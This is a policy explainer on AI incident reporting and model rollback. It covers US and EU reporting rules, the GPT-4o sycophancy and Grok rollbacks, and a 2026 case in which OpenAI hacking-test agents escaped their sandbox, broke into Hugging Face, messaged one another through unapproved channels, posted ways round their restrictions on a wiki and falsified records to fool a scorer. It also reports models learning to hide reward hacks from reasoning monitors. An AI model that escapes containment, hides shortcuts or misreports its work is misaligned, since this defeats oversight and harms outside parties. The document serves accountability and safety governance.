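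Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out for critical infrastructure. In the hospital example, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach could expire on 6 March, four days before the developer heard about the injured patient.

A European report also contains much more than a Californian one. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it includes the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the company's response and a root cause analysis. The company may provide the root cause later, but it must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and send a final report within 60 days after that.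 Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report them.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 of the Act allows European regulators to share some of the information with American regulators.

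Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 73 will separately require providers of those systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Their deadlines are also two, ten and 15 days, without the five-day category for cyberattacks. The two-day limit covers disruption of critical infrastructure and any "widespread infringement", which harms people in several countries. A provider may file an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes, so an AI developer cannot rely on it to interpret the Code.

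### Deadlines in other industries

| Rule | First report due | When the clock starts | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident or of the imminent risk | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Determination or reasonable belief; for imminent risk, its discovery | Optional unless the state writes new rules |
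| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | Every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness of the incident by the provider or, where applicable, the system's user | Completion of an incomplete first report |
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.72 | 1 hour for an emergency; 4 or 8 hours for most other events | Declaration of the emergency; otherwise the event itself | Written report within 60 days for many events |
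| US medical device makers, 21 CFR 803 | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action | Awareness of the event; for the shorter limit, awareness that urgent action is needed | Within 30 days of new information |
| US aircraft operators, 49 CFR 830 | Immediately | The accident or listed serious incident | Written report within 10 days of an accident |

In its long-standing form, 10 CFR 50.72 requires a nuclear plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. Under a related rule, operators are expected to be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes of seeing the signs, so they cannot gain time by delaying the declaration. They report by telephone and write up the details later. The Commission posts most of these notifications on its website.

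Such short deadlines are practical because the events are easy to recognise. Operators know whether the reactor has shut down automatically, and an airline knows whether one of its aircraft has caught fire in flight. An AI developer, however, may need days to establish whether its model caused an injury in another organisation's building. This justifies a longer deadline for events the developer has to investigate before it can recognise them, but not 15 days for a model that has plainly escaped control and hurt someone.

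Under the device rule, the 30 days begin once any employee becomes aware of a reportable event, so a manufacturer cannot claim ignorance because a sales representative failed to pass on a complaint. SB 53 does not specify who in the company must have discovered an incident. If an engineer sees it a week before a vice-president hears about it, the company can argue that the reporting period began on the later date.

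### Four test cases

| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known harm | Not reportable | Within 5 days |
| An agent leaves its test environment and hurts nobody | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Within 5 days if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A user dies after long conversations with a chatbot | Almost certainly not reportable | Within 10 days if the company reasonably suspects that the model contributed |
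| Staff find a broken safeguard before anyone has exploited it | Not reportable | Not reportable on its own |

**Stolen weights.** California's incident-reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the authorities about stolen model weights until the theft causes death or injury, because it does not count as a critical safety incident before then. The 24-hour rule has the same limit, since, read literally, it applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. The authorities could help most before the thief uses the model. The thief can remove its safeguards and use it for years, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, may still require the developer to tell someone.

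Suppose an agent taking a hacking test finds a flaw in the network, reaches the internet and breaks into a stranger's server. It has escaped its developer's control, but the loss-of-control category requires an injury. The deception category may not apply either, because exploiting a flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. California similarly said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In the EU, the attack arguably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a developer could argue that it need not report an attack by a purely internal model.

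If a distressed person dies after a chatbot gives them bad advice, the single death is far below California's catastrophic threshold, and the chatbot has not escaped anyone's control. The EU's Code covers the death, but the company has to decide whether its model "indirectly" led to it. The person may have had many other troubles, and the company may know only what a newspaper has printed. Device manufacturers face the same uncertainty, but they must report if the information reasonably suggests that a device *may* have contributed to a death, and they make the final judgement later.

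None of the incident rules for AI models would have required Anthropic to report the eleven-month gap in its filter if nobody had exploited it. Under the Code, a company should include data on near misses in its fuller report on a serious incident if it can reasonably connect the two. A nuclear plant that finds that neither of its emergency cooling pumps can start must report it within eight hours, even if the pumps weren't needed. A device manufacturer has 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

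### Broad or narrow definitions

Broad definitions of a reportable incident give authorities a chance to act before anyone is hurt. They also produce more cases to learn from, which matters when severe incidents are rare, and the information can help legislators. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect more frequent and consequential incidents in which models exploit unknown flaws or break into outside databases. They argue that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

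The main drawback of a broad reporting rule is the volume of minor reports. Suppose a developer's agents run ten million sessions a day, and in one of every 100,000 an agent exceeds its permissions, such as by opening a file in the wrong folder. A rule that covered every such violation would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single company. California's office would have to review all of them, and a serious one could easily wait for weeks.

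The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices. To cope, it once let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems to a separate database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that this database contained nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions for 2016, while the public database had 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions. A surgeon who consulted the public database would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The agency ended the programme in 2019.

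Before SB 53 became law, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association objected that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' operational burdens, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). His objection to vagueness is fair for the deception category, where a developer has to estimate a change in catastrophic risk. But lawmakers could make the law both broader and clearer by listing events that a developer can observe. For example, "Someone copied the weights without permission" covers more cases than California's present wording and takes less judgement to apply.

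Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The EU's template and the American device rule both state that a report is not an admission of fault, but neither promises immunity. A company may still prefer not to investigate, because every deadline that runs from discovery or awareness gives it a reason to know less. Signatories to the EU's Code must search for incidents, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they identify them.

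The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who can read incident reports than to let companies report less. A description of a working way around a safeguard would help attackers, so it should not be public while the fault remains. The authority can still warn other developers confidentially. Because California keeps its reports confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the state acted on them, and the reports are so short that the state may learn little from them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

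The right definition also depends on what the reports are for. Emergency responders need a few fast reports about dangers they can still limit, while researchers looking for patterns need many detailed reports and can wait for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals for AI incident reporting have different policy goals and sometimes conflicting designs.

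In American aviation, operators must immediately report accidents and a short list of serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence. This division would also suit AI. Compulsory reports of stolen weights and attacks on outside computers would not overwhelm the office receiving them, because there are few frontier developers and such incidents should be rare. Minor violations by agents are better reported in periodic summaries or through a confidential voluntary system. No independent body yet collects confidential reports from AI developers as NASA does from pilots.

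In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI itself would have to report more under such a change.

### What authorities have received so far

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, so there are few results to examine. California has accepted reports since its law took effect in January 2026. Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed yet. New York will not start receiving reports until 2027.

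OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that uncertainty about which incidents must be reported may partly explain the difference. If so, the AI Office could learn of more incidents by clarifying that it wants reports of attacks by models as well as attacks on them.

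California's first summary of incidents under SB 53 may list none. Zero could be the correct count even if an AI agent had broken into a dozen companies without hurting anyone. To make the figure informative, the state would also need to count the events that developers investigated and decided not to report.

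## How a harmful model or update is withdrawn

Even after the authorities receive a report, the developer still has to stop the harm itself. It usually does this through a rollback, which replaces a deployed model or setting with an earlier version known to be acceptable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can move every user back within about a day. But staff first have to notice the fault and be allowed to act, and a rollback does not undo anything the model has already done.

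### What can be reverted

An AI product has several parts that staff can change, and change back, separately.

| Part | How staff reverse a change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load an earlier saved model onto the servers | Slow, and users lose the update's improvements too |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Restore the earlier text | The model may not follow the instructions reliably |
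| Safety filters | Restore the earlier settings, or tighten them | Strict filters also block harmless requests |
| Tool permissions, such as browsing the web or running code | Revoke them | Tasks stop halfway |
| Access | Block accounts, limit use or close the service | Innocent customers lose the service too |

The saved version needs to include the prompt, filter settings and permissions used with the old weights. Otherwise staff may restore the old weights under a new prompt, a combination nobody has tested.

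### A rollback plan step by step

For example, before a developer updates an agent that edits files for business customers, staff save the current version and confirm that they can still load it. They then release the new version in stages, to perhaps 1 per cent of customers, then 10 per cent, then everyone, moving on only if measurements stay within limits.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

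At each stage, the developer's staff compare customers on the new version with those still on the old one. They might count complaints, attempts by the agent to exceed its permissions, and deleted files that customers had to recover. They also need stop conditions written before the release, because people who worked on the update have reasons to explain away bad results after launch. One such condition might be "roll back if the agent deletes any customer's files without being told to". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that restricting a deployed model depends on thresholds set in advance and on continuous logging and monitoring.

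Some stop conditions can work without a human decision. Fortune (2026) reported that missing OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving urgent alerts triggers an automatic pause. In other cases, a particular person must have the power to act. A release may need the chief executive's approval, but the engineer on duty overnight should be able to reverse it alone, because a mistaken reversal only leaves customers with the previous model for a few hours.

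Staff move customers back to the previous version in batches to avoid overloading the servers. They then repeat the requests that exposed the fault to check that it is gone, and confirm that no server still runs the new version. Finally, the company tells customers what went wrong and on which dates, so that they can look for damaged files, and notifies the authorities if the law requires it.

Restoring a withdrawn version requires its own conditions. After its agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model trains, while staff built an automated monitor for them. Most of this training then resumed,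 but Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some environments would stay off until someone had reviewed them by hand.

### Measures short of a shutdown

A full withdrawal can harm customers who did nothing wrong, so developers may hesitate to order one. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe a range of responses that developers can combine:

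- blocking particular users, or keeping access only for approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing abilities or features, such as customers' option to train the model further;
- forbidding certain uses, or cutting the model off from outside tools;
- shutting the model down.

In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. This makes it practical to run agents on the model, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers and adding protections before it raises the limit again.

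The exception for approved customers only works if attackers cannot pose as them. In a second case, users of a leaked model learn to defeat another company's filters and obtain instructions for making a dangerous virus. That company considers leaving approved customers connected, but concludes attackers could break into their accounts, so it shuts everyone out.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for these choices by writing response plans, agreeing on triggers and arranging substitutes for customers who cannot do without the service. They also recommend giving the process one clear owner, perhaps a round-the-clock security team.

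A partial measure can also fail to stop the harm. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce undressed images of women and children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". After the restriction, fewer people could make such images on X, but the model could still produce them.

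### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model is OpenAI's withdrawal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

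The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update.

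| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it, then watched early use and feedback for two days |
| Sunday 27 April | Saw clearly that the behaviour was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed explanation |

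The prompt change removed much of the harmful effect within hours. The rollback, which removed the cause, took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares OpenAI's account to a good engineering report on a service outage. He thinks the company's biggest mistake was overruling its testers because of automated tests and A/B results. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting flattery, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings. It had just trained the model to earn those ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well.

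OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Had these rules applied in April, OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease and stopped the update before most users received it.

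### How exposure adds up

Exposure is the number of times people use a faulty version before it is gone:

exposure = use per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revert)

OpenAI's first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation a week, spread evenly over time, there would be about 3 million conversations an hour. The table applies the formula to the April dates and shows what exposure would have been if OpenAI had given the update to only 1 per cent of users.

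| Stage | Approximate time | Conversations, full release | Conversations, 1 per cent of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 48 hours | 144 million | 1.4 million |
| Decide | 24 hours | 72 million | 0.7 million |
| Revert | 24 hours | 72 million | 0.7 million |
| Total | 96 hours | 288 million | 2.9 million |

These figures are rough because OpenAI gave days rather than hours, many people use ChatGPT more than once a week, and some were using other models. The row for reverting is too high because users moved back gradually on the last day. The formula counts conversations, most of which probably did no harm. The prompt change on Sunday night made later conversations safer but didn't reduce their number.

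Detection took half the time, so an earlier warning would have helped more than a faster switch. However, rare faults take longer to appear in a staged release. If a fault harms one conversation in 100,000 and one in 20 affected users reports it, a full release with 30 harmful conversations an hour produces the first report after about 40 minutes on average. If the release reaches only 1 per cent of users, the first report takes nearly three days on average.

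In both cases, about 20 harmful conversations happen, on average, by the time of the first report. If the company then needs 48 hours to decide and revert, the fault causes another 1,440 harmful conversations under a full release but only about 14 under the small one. A developer therefore has to keep a stage small for long enough to hear about rare harms, and a launch date can make that difficult.

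### Grok's 16 hours

xAI had a different kind of failure in July 2025. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code around Grok added a set of old instructions to the ones it followed when replying to posts on X. One told it not to be afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began praising Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

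xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the chatbot's replies off that afternoon, 16 hours after the change. It then removed instructions from the prompt in experiments to find the ones responsible, deleted the whole added set, and reran the posts that had set off the bad replies. Because the fault lay outside the weights, xAI did not have to load an older model.

The reversal took much less time than OpenAI's, but Grok had been replying publicly on X, where thousands of people can read one post, rather than in private conversations like ChatGPT's. The exposure formula would therefore need to count readers as well as replies. Correcting the code also left the existing posts online, so xAI had to remove them separately, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

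xAI had already had trouble controlling changes. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company reversed it once users noticed, which they could do because xAI let them read the prompt, according to Fortune (2025). In May another unauthorised edit had Grok bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The July instructions arrived through a change to other code, which a check on edits to the prompt could easily miss.

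Change control requires each change to be reviewed, approved and recorded before it takes effect, and to be reversible. To prevent the July failure, xAI would have needed to apply change control to everything that could alter Grok's input, and to test the finished product, including all the added instructions, before release.

### Training that teaches a model to hide shortcuts

A fault in training is harder to undo because it changes the weights. As an example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which what a model wrote in its reasoning could affect its reward. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. If training punishes a model for mentioning shortcuts,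 the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those features accurately reflect the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

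Google used the run to estimate the effect of such training and did not include it in any production model, so the figures do not show whether any released Gemini model learned to hide shortcuts in the same way. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Hiding the reasoning from the grader protects later training but does not repair a model that has already learned to hide shortcuts. To undo the damage, a developer has to go back to a copy saved before the faulty training and retrain from there, which can be expensive for a large model.

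Anthropic accidentally let the grader see the models' reasoning while training models that it later released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post on the company's disclosures, reports that the mistake affected about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. The mistake also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. One reader objected that the reasoning should not have affected the reward for the kinds of task involved, such as office work. Others replied that an automated grader would mark down a model that wrote about cheating.

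The post argues that someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the grader saw would probably have found the error. It was present in 8 per cent of episodes, so the chance of missing it was 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of catching it. The post suggests catching faults that rare with an automatic test that alters the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. A developer that runs such a test before training avoids having to decide whether to withdraw a popular model.

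### What a rollback cannot reach

A developer cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because most of the restrictions would be unenforceable. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but other copies kept circulating. Releasing an open model is therefore close to irreversible, so the tests before release have to be thorough.

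Stopping an agent does not reverse what it did. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the internet found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that they left 18,000 posts there, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. The agents' activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, but the posts were on someone else's website, so OpenAI could not remove them by changing its own model. A developer needs a record of every action an agent takes outside the company, or it will not know whom to warn or what to repair.

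Some customers build products around one version of a model, and their software may fail when that version disappears. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives. Microsoft could easily withdraw its microblogging chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, because few people had come to depend on them. Users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow for sudden restrictions, so that customers have a reason to arrange a substitute.

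The older version may have faults of its own. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the lawsuit concerns versions like the one OpenAI restored as the safe choice. Anthropic would not have avoided its training error by replacing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which had the same error.

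A rollback can make matters worse. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had a disused program, which began sending unwanted orders. Staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, but the disused program was on those too, and it started running there. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff could have learned what the old version would do by testing it beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing several versions at once when it is unclear whether the previous one has the same fault.

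### Chemical plants, recalls and groundings

The American process safety rule requires chemical plants to do much of this work before a change. An employer must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. After a significant modification, a pre-startup review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, procedures are ready and workers have been trained before hazardous chemicals enter the process.

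The requirement to state how long a change will last addresses the danger that a temporary fix will stay in place until it fails. In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, whose design nobody qualified had checked. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. The prompt OpenAI wrote late on a Sunday night was also a temporary fix, and the company replaced it with a full rollback the next day. A company that left such a prompt in place for months might find that a later update had made it useless.

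Product recalls show how a developer might check that a withdrawal is complete. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's recall guidelines, a company's plan specifies how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and what share of the businesses that received the product will be contacted to confirm that they acted. The most thorough checks cover 100 per cent of them. Carmakers have to rely on owners to bring their cars in, and roughly a third of recalled cars in the United States never get repaired. An AI developer can do much better with models on its own servers, because it can check every server without asking customers to do anything, but it has no comparable way to check copies on other companies' machines.

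When regulators ground an aircraft, the manufacturer needs their approval before it can fly again. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and allowed it to return only in November 2020, after approving new software and pilot training.

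Like a quick change to a prompt, the reminder to pilots reduced the danger but left the cause in place. The FAA had an estimate of the remaining risk but had not set a level at which it would ground the MAX. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to bring back what they had withdrawn or paused. That is reasonable for a flattering chatbot, but if a model has helped someone attempt a mass killing, the public would have good reason to want outside approval before it returns, as the MAX needed.

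### Promises to withdraw a model, and drills

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. The European Commission can also request a withdrawal or recall under the AI Act and fine a provider that does not comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but does not require them to show that they can switch a model off.

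In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to shut a system down temporarily if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic made a more specific commitment in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from October 2024 and is no longer in force. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and neither those nor adequate interim measures were possible, Anthropic would replace it with a model below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

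Drills appear mainly in the older documents. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) recommended safety drills at least once a year, and Anthropic promised in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to run exercises for emergencies, including severe attacks on a deployed model's safeguards. Both companies have since replaced these documents, and neither has published how long a rehearsed withdrawal took. American nuclear plants, by comparison, must hold a full emergency exercise every two years while federal inspectors watch and evaluate it.

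An AI company could run a simple rollback drill. On an ordinary working day, a manager tells the engineer on duty, without warning, that the current model has a serious fault. The engineer moves 1 per cent of users to the saved version while a colleague times each step and notes which customers' software breaks. This would show how long the company takes to decide and revert. To measure detection as well, staff could plant a harmless fault in a small test release and time how long the monitoring team takes to find it.

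## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to shut down a model in a real emergency. The company was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find ways of cheating on the test. Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut them off. OpenAI realised only a week later that the intruders were its own agents.

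### The sequence of events

The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices at around this time |
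| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashes, staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
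| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruders reached any OpenAI data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the source |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI later established that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. According to updates to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), they had also used four accounts on four other online services.

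Models had escaped before. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model got out of its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. At Anthropic, a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to the wider internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

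### Who approved the test and what oversight it had

OpenAI has not made public who approved the test conditions. It had removed the filters that block dangerous hacking, as it usually does when it measures the most its models can do. That left the isolated environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

OpenAI describes the testing as routine. The main model was never due for release, and the company has not said publicly whether anyone had rated it Critical, the level at which it requires safeguards during development. The test may therefore have gone ahead without the reports, committee review and executive decision that a release requires, even though the model was more dangerous in this setting than a filtered commercial model.

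OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not use its automated monitors for models' written reasoning on these tests, although it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

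The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden. A reviewer could have removed these tasks beforehand or given agents an approved way to report that a task was broken.

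### From the first warning to the shutdown

Staff noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. The internal team that saw agents reach the internet in late May also saw them exchange messages through an unapproved channel. On 27 June the staff on call traced a security alert to the hacking test and found such messages again, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. But on 5 July the leaders responsible for the response did not know about this channel or understand why it mattered. They had the damaged service repaired, and testing resumed two days later.

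OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It has not said whether the team in May reported what it saw, why the staff on 27 June considered it safe to continue, or who authorised the restart on 7 July. If someone had paused the tests on 27 June until the company understood the agents' behaviour, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The alert on 19 July was about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

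OpenAI then moved quickly, informing Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. It also promised to contact the owners of the other services the agents had used. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. OpenAI briefed the Safety and Security Committee regularly during the response, but has not disclosed when the committee first heard of the problem or whether anyone had told it about the events of May, June and early July.

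On 20 July staff blocked the test from running and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July they reported having shut down all work using the main model's family. Six days later they found another version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too. OpenAI also encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it.

Most of the delay was in deciding to stop the test. Staff shut it down within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but 23 days after the alert on 27 June. A rollback drill would have exposed this weakness only if it had also tested whether the person who received an ambiguous warning would stop the work.

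### Why California did not require a report

A state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that category arguably did not apply either.

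When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means they could find. KQED reads the law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception as covering OpenAI's test entirely, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception. Their reading fits the text of the law better. They consider the condition on increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

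The outside investigation published in August strengthens the case for deception, because it found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own work. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and the condition on catastrophic risk still applies, so the official's conclusion is defensible. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to settle these questions before it reports anything, even though reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

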